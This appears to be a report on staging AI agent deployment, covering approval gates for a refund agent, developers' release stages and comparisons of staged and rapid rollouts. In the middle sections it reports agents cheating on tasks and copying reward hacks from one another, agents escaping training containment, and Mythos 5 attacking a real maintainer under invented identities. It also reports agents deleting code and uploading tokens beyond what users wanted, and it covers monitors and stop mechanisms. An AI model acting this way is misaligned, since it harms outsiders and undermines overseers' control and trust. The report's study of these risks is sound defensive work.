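| Evidence | The first 775 claims up to $100 from a random 5% of customers, starting on 1 March |
| Who checks | A senior employee outside the project, who decides each claim before seeing the agent's answer |
| What counts as a harmful error | Paying an excluded claim, paying the wrong amount, refusing a valid claim, or telling a customer something false |
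| Move up | No more than three harmful errors, no attempt at a forbidden action, and passes in fresh tests of the stop mechanism and alerts |
| Hold | Four to seven harmful errors, or incomplete logs |
| Move back to running alongside staff | Eight or more harmful errors, or one attempt at a forbidden action |
| Decision-maker | The finance manager, in writing, within a week of the last check |
| Expiry | After six months, or on any change to the model, instructions, tools or refund rules |

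At 15 claims a day, this takes about 52 days and, if each check takes five minutes, about 65 hours of the senior employee's time. As with approvers, the shop should measure this employee's catch rate with planted errors, and tighten the threshold if the rate is low.

The table treats forbidden actions separately because an average can hide them. Paying one customer $10 too much and emailing one customer's address to a stranger would both count as one error in 775, but the shop may be willing to accept an occasional small overpayment and not a single leaked address. The decision also needs a deadline, because otherwise an agent that has met every criterion can wait months for a meeting while employees keep approving payments unnecessarily.

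Once the agent pays up to $100 alone, it needs new conditions for moving back. One option is to require approval again if employees find five or more wrong refunds in a random sample of 300. If they notice every error in the sample, this rule would wrongly pull back an agent with an error rate of 0.5% only about 2% of the time, and would pull back one with a rate of 3% about 95% of the time. At 15 refunds a day, the sample takes 20 days to collect, so some events should move the agent back at once, such as a payment above its limit, a gap in the log, or a failed test of the stop mechanism.

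Moving an agent back should require less evidence than moving it up. Restoring approval unnecessarily takes some staff time, but leaving a faulty agent in place may cost the shop thousands of dollars before the statistics become convincing. For the same reason, the person on duty should be able to move the agent back alone, even though only the finance manager can move it up. After a repair, the count restarts from zero because the old record describes the agent before it was repaired.

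### When a good record does not carry over

Every calculation above assumes that future work will resemble the sample. That assumption most often fails when the agent gets harder tasks. Suppose 285 of the 300 clean refunds were simple and 15 involved several items or a disputed delivery. Fifteen difficult claims without an error support only an error rate below about 18% for claims of that kind. If the shop raises the spending limit and difficult claims become more common, the 1% bound no longer applies. The shop can avoid this problem by counting difficult claims separately and including more of them in the pilot.

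Changing an agent's model can change its error rate even when the work stays the same. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

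Versions of one company's model can differ widely too. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. But a newer model isn't always an improvement. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors in simulations with some safeguards switched off. So when a supplier replaces the model, the shop should repeat the offline tests and have the agent work alongside staff for a period before it pays anyone again.

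Gray Swan's rates can help a shop choose between models, but they don't measure how often an agent makes mistakes on refunds. They are also imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the tracker can't reliably distinguish it from close competitors. Gray Swan funds the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Changing an agent's instructions can matter as much as changing its model. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess, and the model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that emphasised the model's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five attempts. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the five attempts alone support only the claim that the model would use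 the program less than about 45% of the time under the new instructions. The experiment shows that some apparent cheating comes from an ambiguous instruction, which the shop can fix.

Attackers also undermine the statistics, because they don't send a random sample of messages. They keep trying until something works, then reuse it. In Gray Swan's November 2026 attack competition, 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 300 against that model would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Resistance to attack also differs from honesty on ordinary tasks. Google's newest models were among the strongest against hidden instructions, according to Faisal, but had higher cheating rates than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. The shop needs separate tests in which people are paid to try to defraud the agent, and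 should measure how many tries they need.

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that agents may also adapt their behaviour to get good results under evaluation. This is more likely when a test is easy to recognise, for example because the customers in it are named "Test User 1". The shop can make its tests look like ordinary work and compare the same measure across stages. If the agent attempts no forbidden actions in 3,000 offline claims but six in its first 3,000 live ones, the offline result was a poor predictor of live behaviour, whatever the reason.

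### How cheating spreads between agents

A shop that tests one agent and then deploys a dozen copies with a shared case history has a further problem, because the agents can learn from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

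When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which software had labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, even though the file was still empty.

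Catching a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the file cheated too. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, and that the example also shows them a method they can copy even after a rejection.

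The behaviour could also carry over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But no agent cheated on the networks' second problem.

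Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings, mainly if they posted them early. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the file labelled as accepted. The model mattered too, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat labelled as accepted.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The percentages don't predict what refund agents will do, but it is easy to imagine the same mechanism in a shop. Suppose the payment system accepts any claim whose "photograph received" box is ticked. One agent ticks the box without having received a photograph, the claim goes through, and eleven other agents can see in the shared history that this works.

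One agent's record isn't enough evidence to move a team of agents up a stage. The shop should test the agents together, plant one such shortcut in the shared history, and count how many agents copy it. It should also follow Vaid's recommendation to label work as accepted only after it passes checks that the agents can't see. Copying also affects the error calculation, because 300 refunds by agents that read one another's work aren't 300 independent runs.

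### Gates and informal drift

Without a gate, people tend to give an agent more autonomy as they get used to it. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use, which The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, shows this in Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

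Experienced users were still paying attention, interrupting the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* suggests that people get better at judging when to intervene. That is plausible, though they may also have moved on to harder tasks that needed more correction. People who disliked the agent may have stopped using it, leaving a more trusting group. Claude Code also asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the increase in autonomy may come from people discovering the setting that changes this.

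Informal trust can have evidence behind it. Someone who has carefully checked 750 independent sessions and found no harmful errors has grounds to believe that fewer than about 0.4% of sessions contain one. After 50 such sessions, the bound is about 6%. But a user can switch on automatic approval without saying how many sessions they checked, what they would have counted as an error, or what would make them switch it off again.

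Drift can also leave an agent with too little autonomy. Anthropic concluded that people gave its models less freedom than the models could handle. A gate with a deadline forces the organization to consider whether an agent should have more autonomy. Without one, people may keep an unnecessary approval step for years out of habit.

Companies' stated plans have recently become more cautious. In VentureBeat's July survey, 75% of respondents at organisations that deploy autonomous agents already allowed some changes to live systems on automated test results alone, or were building towards it within a year. In August, the figure was 56%, and the share who expected to keep human review had risen from 20% to 42%. The two surveys had different respondents, and more of August's were final decision-makers on AI purchases. But even among those decision-makers, the share allowing or building towards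 such changes fell from 88% to 61%. Plumb notes that the data don't show why plans changed. The surveys also cover what companies permit or plan, and an employee's own settings may be looser.

The shop can find out by logging every change to an approval setting and who made it. If three employees have turned off approval for small refunds since the spring, the finance manager should turn it back on and start the count of 775 claims.

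## How AI developers stage the release of their own agents

The shop's gates cover only its own decisions. By the time the shop buys a refund agent, the developer has already decided who may use the model, what the model can access during testing and whether the product must get approval before acting. The developer can also change the product's default permissions after the sale.

### The stages open to a developer

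A developer usually starts by testing a new model in a closed environment. Its researchers then use the model there for real research, often in much larger and longer runs. Next, other employees use it for ordinary work, then selected customers try it, and finally the company releases it to everyone. The company may later loosen the product's default permissions, which gives the agent more autonomy without changing who can use it.

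| Stage | What it newly exposes | Who can object beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Contained testing | The developer's test systems, and outsiders if isolation fails | Research and security staff |
| Internal research use | Anything that long runs can reach while nobody reads each step | Research and security staff, internal safety reviewers |
| Wider staff use | Company code, messages and live systems | Internal safety reviewers, senior managers |
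| Selected customers | Those customers' data and systems | The customers, and any outside testers the developer invites |
| General release | Everyone the agent can affect, including through deliberate misuse | Invited outside testers, and regulators where the law gives them the power |
| Looser default permissions | The files and accounts of existing users | Users and administrators who notice the change |

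Outsiders have very little say before a model reaches customers, and employees who object may not be able to stop a launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its sales, approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

Outside testing often depends on an invitation from the developer. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released that model without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time the company had bypassed the institute. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers expertise and says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), acknowledges in *The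 AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks.

AI developers staged the release of language models before they did so with agents. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse by then. OpenAI had good reason to wait between releases because it could not recall a version once people had downloaded it. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can withdraw it more easily. But an agent can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, whereas GPT-2 could do little harm until somebody used its text.

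### How Claude Code came to ask less often

Anthropic has extended Claude Code's autonomy in steps since releasing it. It originally asked the user to approve each command and file change. Users who tired of this could confine the agent to an isolated environment or switch off all permission checks, though Anthropic describes the second option as unsafe in most situations.

Anthropic's own employees used the agent too, and the company kept a log of what went wrong. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared versions of some code. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter a live database. The agents were trying to help but went further than their users wanted. Anthropic tuned auto mode's reviewer to catch this kind of mistake, and in March 2026 offered the mode as an option. It then recommended auto mode mainly to people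 who would otherwise switch off all checks. It called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action.

In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those using the agent through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, so that administrators had time to review the change. The company based its decision to change the default partly on the comparison described earlier, in which auto mode caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

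It also had evidence that many users had already stopped approving each action. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Auto mode ignores the broadest standing rules, so the new default was stricter for people who had written them and looser for people who had been reading every request.

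Before the change, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research plant artificial attacks in records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer in response to the results, and its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the reviewer now caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had seen. But Anthropic didn't publish a threshold set beforehand, so customers can't tell what result would have kept manual approval as the default.

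Individuals got the new default first, while large companies had extra time to examine it. This order is debatable. Individuals are less able to test an automated reviewer, but a mistake inside a large company's systems could do more damage.

An organisation on a Team plan could have moved to automated review in August without formally deciding to do so. Anthropic left organisation-wide settings unchanged, so an administrator can prevent this by fixing the setting for the whole organisation. Administrators should also watch for later announcements. In October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on the same plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

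### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI tightened its staged release process after agents escaped during internal testing. The July attack on Hugging Face, described earlier, led the company to pause reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity.

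On 20 September another model reached the internet while training on a search task. It found a gap in the network restrictions that let it send questions to a public chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. An automatic shutdown should have ended the run much sooner, but Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) both report that it failed.

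OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of network blocking. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) concludes that the security improvements made after July were insufficient. That is clearly true of the isolation and the shutdown. The monitoring worked much better, finding the breach within minutes, but early detection is much less useful if a run then continues for hours.

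### Reviews, safety cases and a faster halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now handles models from training to release. It divides their use into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the release.

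During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring to prevent harm. It doesn't yet trust alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend) to do this alone. Models at this stage haven't finished their safety training, and they may take huge numbers of actions that no person reads. Research can also involve larger groups of agents than customers would use. 日本時事新聞 gives OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working on one mathematical problem. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the isolated environment.

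Wider staff use removes much of that isolation. The model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI considers this step a major change in risk. Before taking it, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its actions. One test replays records of employees' past work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see how the new model behaves in the same situations. By default, employees who use Codex must also have an automated reviewer that sends risky actions back to them for a decision.

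Before general release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alerts from the staff stage. It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It limits some products to selected customers. For example, its Daybreak programme for cyber defence gives stronger capabilities only to experts OpenAI has vetted. These limits may be permanent rather than a step towards general release.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it doesn't claim to have reached that standard.

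A safety case can include evidence that an error count leaves out. For example, a developer could argue that even a badly behaved model couldn't reach the internet, citing the results of attempted escapes. But while an error count can be checked against a threshold, a safety case needs a reviewer who is willing to reject it, and at OpenAI that reviewer may be a colleague of the people who want to continue.

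To stop models faster, OpenAI built a central system that connects all the work its models do on its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system fails. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written an off switch into their program.

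The 35 seconds start when a person or system decides to stop the model, so they exclude the time needed to notice and judge a problem. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before a person started the review. If that reviewer had decided within ten minutes and Control Room had worked, the model could still have run for almost half an hour, but it would have stopped about two hours earlier than it did. The system covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, so a shop using an OpenAI model still needs its own way to stop refunds.

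### When a test affects real people

In July 2026 UK AISI ran a cyber security challenge 122 times across seven models, asking agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. That model completed 43 runs and accounted for nine of the ten, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it warned that in several cases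 the outcome had depended on alert people, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

The agents reached outsiders through a connection that the testers had left open on purpose, and did not breach the barrier around AISI's other systems. For the maintainer, this was no different from encountering a deployed agent, so a test environment has to protect outsiders as well as the tester's own computers. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

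The test's design also contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it had to exceed the task's limits to solve the challenge. Nobody had told it to avoid deceiving people, because AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training. But agents also exceeded those limits in some runs with correct instructions, so better instructions alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

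AISI also took about three days to notice the behaviour, because it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring raised an alert only on the morning of 28 July. Staff then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour.

AISI researchers later replayed the most serious run in a simulation without an internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they asked it separately about the same situation, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" greatly reduced the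 attacks, but the model still continued in three of 25 samples. The researchers note that such an instruction would normally come from the user or the system's operator, and might carry more weight if it did.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, but the researchers suspect it behaved better partly because it recognised that it might be in an alignment test. A developer therefore can't clear a model for the next stage by asking whether it would do something harmful, and good behaviour in an obvious test is only slightly more reassuring than the model's answer.

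Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it by offering a plausible excuse for the harmful action. Claude Code's auto mode avoids part of this problem by showing the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, without the agent's explanations.

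AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". The figure of nine runs in 43 can't be applied to a shop's refund agent, since the shop would use a model with its safeguards on and for a very different task. But the refund agent, like the agents in the tests, needs limits on what it can reach.

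### The dispute over pace

Developers have a good argument for moving models into real use, because some failures don't appear in short tests. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that had taken misaligned actions while OpenAI staff were using it. The company used those cases to test new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the actions, and then redeployed the model internally. It judged the remaining misses to be low in severity, although in one the model explored other live machines without good reason and tried to enter some belonging to other employees. OpenAI also found a weakness that a ten-minute test would probably have missed. The model remembered instructions less reliably during long runs, and OpenAI changed its training to address this, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

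Replaying known failures shows whether safeguards catch those failures but is less informative about new ones, so developers always have some reason to learn from actual use. The case for doing so is strongest when the people exposed to the agent have agreed to take part and can stop it. OpenAI's employees knew they were using a new model, but the open-source maintainer in the UK test had not agreed to take part. Public release produces much more varied evidence than staff use, partly because it exposes many more people who never chose to take part.

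A slow public release is only a partial safeguard, because a developer can use a model internally long before outsiders see it. Lehane writes that AI agents can already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, although AI systems don't yet improve themselves without human involvement. If a company uses each model to help build the next, it may be well into developing a successor while outsiders are still waiting to test the current one. Delaying public release would then widen the gap between what the company has and what anyone else has examined.

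External tests completed before a model's public release may still come too late to prevent problems during the developer's internal use. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer reported finishing all its external tests for scheming, cyber attacks and situational awareness before broad internal use, while another reported finishing its external tests only afterwards. These answers date from July 2025, and company practice may have changed since.

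In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

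The wait would give outsiders a chance to examine a model before it speeds up further research. But if the developer can continue after 90 days whatever the evaluators find, the wait only delays that research. Sixty days could also be too short. AISI took about nine weeks after its July incident to complete the first phase of its security improvements, and that involved only one organisation repairing its own tests. Somebody would also have to define "much stronger", and a developer could try to stay below that threshold by making several smaller improvements.

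OpenAI favours both joint action by developers and government intervention. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports measures that change companies' incentives and help them coordinate, but postpones its detailed proposals about pace. Coordination matters because a company that waits alone may lose its lead to a competitor that doesn't.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic would help write rules for its own market and could afford evaluators and legal work more easily than a new competitor. Lehane argues that frontier safety rules should cover only the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, which would exempt most small firms but not a challenger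 trying to join that group. The waiting period would initially delay the leading companies most, because they are the most likely to have a much stronger model to hold back. The charge is stronger against rules that let those companies choose their own evaluators or decide when a model is capable enough to trigger the wait.

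## How staged and rapid deployment compare in risk and value

Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of staged and rapid deployment for AI agents. A good one might randomly assign half of 200 similar companies to start small and the other half to launch at full scope, then track profits, failures and harm to customers for a year. The nearest evidence comes from studies of programmers, surveys of managers and the histories of a few companies.

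### Faster work at software companies

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of code changes the average active developer proposed each month increased from about 21 to 44, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly.

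Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By this method, AI accounts for roughly a 1.5-fold increase in output. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at once and could have come from better models or something unrelated to AI.

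The rollout was fast in some respects, since the company didn't cap spending on AI tools and pressed everyone to use them. But no similar company tried a slower rollout for comparison, and the full gain took months to arrive. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. A company that delays deployment therefore delays the experience that raises output, but one that deploys everything on the first day shouldn't plan on the full gain immediately.

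Human review declined as output grew. The share of changes reviewed by at least one other person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A steady reversal rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers usually reverse a change that breaks something obvious. It is weaker evidence against undiscovered security holes, especially with fewer people looking, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out harm to quality. Programmers can also undo most code changes before release, so their work is a poor guide to tasks that are harder to undo, like payments.

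*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a related pattern in public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific users may explain it. The review rate was below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", but it was only about 50% for the same group before coding agents were in use.

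More code also doesn't mean proportionally more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Among developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools, up to agents that work unattended, the number of saved code changes rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but total use of new apps didn't increase.

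Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. Adding unattended agents to interactive ones raised the number of saved changes from 2.4 to 2.8 times its original level, a modest gain for a large increase in autonomy. Their study is observational, and software may differ from other work. Still, a company estimating what it would lose by launching slowly should count finished results. If a shop's warehouse can inspect only 100 returned kettles a day, an agent that decides 300 claims a day will mostly lengthen the warehouse's queue. The shop would therefore lose less from delaying the agent by a month than it might expect from the agent's speed.

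### What surveys say about failures

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* report of January 2026. Only 21% said their organisation had mature governance for agents. Deloitte also reports that companies succeeding with agents start with lower-risk uses and scale deliberately. This is the most direct support for staging in any of the surveys, but well-run companies may start cautiously and succeed for other reasons. Managers whose projects went well may also remember them as more deliberate than they were. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance and paid for its own survey.

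Surveys of AI agent failures give very different figures. In a Harris Poll of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, 53% of British respondents had seen an agent break company policy in ways that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% overall (The News International, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue*, 2026). Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, sponsored the poll. The figure in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026), published a month later, comes from ServiceNow, which sells workplace automation. The figure in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) comes from a survey by the research firm EMA.

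These surveys measured different events. An agent can act outside its intended scope without breaking a policy, and a security incident may do no damage. Like the VentureBeat survey described earlier, they also counted companies instead of tasks, so their figures aren't error rates. An earlier Dataiku poll had only 75 British respondents, according to IT Brief UK. If the newer poll had as few, sampling error means the true figure behind its 53% could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 64%. That whole range would still be above the overall average, though companies that monitor their agents better may simply notice more violations.

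*Running Fast to Get to the Middle*, from the automation company Jitterbit, comes closer to comparing strategies. It describes British companies as cautious, with almost no risk of project failure, and American companies as taking more risks for the highest financial returns in the world. But in Dataiku's poll, Britain was the country with the alarming number of misbehaving agents. Both results could be true, because a project can succeed even if its agent sometimes breaks the rules. Neither is a sound basis for choosing a deployment speed, partly because American and British companies also differ in size, industry, labour costs and much else.

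### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its customer service assistant had handled two-thirds of the company's chats in its first month of global use. According to the announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time employees across 23 markets. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied as with human staff, repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna also stopped hiring for more than a year.

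In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). He soon clarified those comments, according to March's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (2025), after many people took them as an admission that the AI had failed. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left, except by hiring freelance customer service agents. Later that year Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 employees and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025).

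Klarna therefore reversed part of its staffing policy and kept the assistant. The company reported all the performance figures itself, and an average satisfaction score from one month can hide poor handling of unusual problems. A gate that measured quality separately for difficult cases might have shown earlier that Klarna still needed people, but it might also have delayed some of the $60 million in savings.

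Commonwealth Bank of Australia made its staffing decision on even weaker evidence. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* says the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while staff reported rising workloads. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

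In August the bank reversed the decision after a union dispute. It admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The staff could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave voluntarily. The admission was about the bank's judgement on jobs, and doesn't show that the bot sorted calls badly.

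The companies differed in other ways that could explain their reversals as well as speed does. Klarna's assistant resolved customers' problems, while the bank's bot directed callers. Klarna shrank mainly by not replacing leavers as it prepared for a stock market listing, whereas the bank cut specific jobs and faced a union. Both companies reduced their staff before they knew how many people they needed. A company can switch off a bot in a minute, but it may need months to rehire and train staff. Staff cuts therefore need their own gate, such as three months of falling workloads that staff and managers both confirm.

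### Waymo and Cruise

Driverless taxis allow a closer comparison, because Waymo and Cruise both operated in San Francisco under the same regulators. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed both to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

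Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and said Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business. Waymo kept its permits and expanded to other cities, including Los Angeles and Austin.

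Waymo and Cruise both staged their deployment of self-driving cars. Each tested with safety drivers before removing them, began with limited areas or hours, and needed permits to progress. Cruise did expand to several cities in quick succession, and people often describe Waymo as the careful company that outlasted a hasty one. But because both companies used stages, comparing them doesn't show what happens without stages, and one crash that began with a human driver's mistake isn't enough to determine whose cars crashed more often.

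Waymo and Cruise differed in many other ways, including their software and owners. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise was founded, and had been carrying members of the public without drivers near Phoenix since 2020. Waymo also had failures, and recalled its software in February 2024 after two of its cars hit the same towed truck within minutes. Both the crash and Cruise's dealings with regulators contributed to its suspension. Cruise lost the regulator's trust, and a staged deployment depends on whoever approves each stage getting an honest account of what went wrong.

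### A worked example over 12 months

No direct comparison of staged and rapid deployment exists, so a company has to estimate the difference from its own figures. Suppose a travel company wants an agent to change customers' bookings. The company has 10,000 of these tasks a month, and the agent would save $5 of labour on each. A wrong booking costs $500 to fix. After testing the agent offline, the company thinks there is an 80% chance that it is good, with an error rate of 0.1%, and a 20% chance that it is bad, with an error rate of 2%.

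At full volume, the agent does $50,000 worth of work a month. A good agent makes 10 errors, costing $5,000, so the company gains $45,000. A bad agent makes 200 errors, costing $100,000, so the company loses $50,000.

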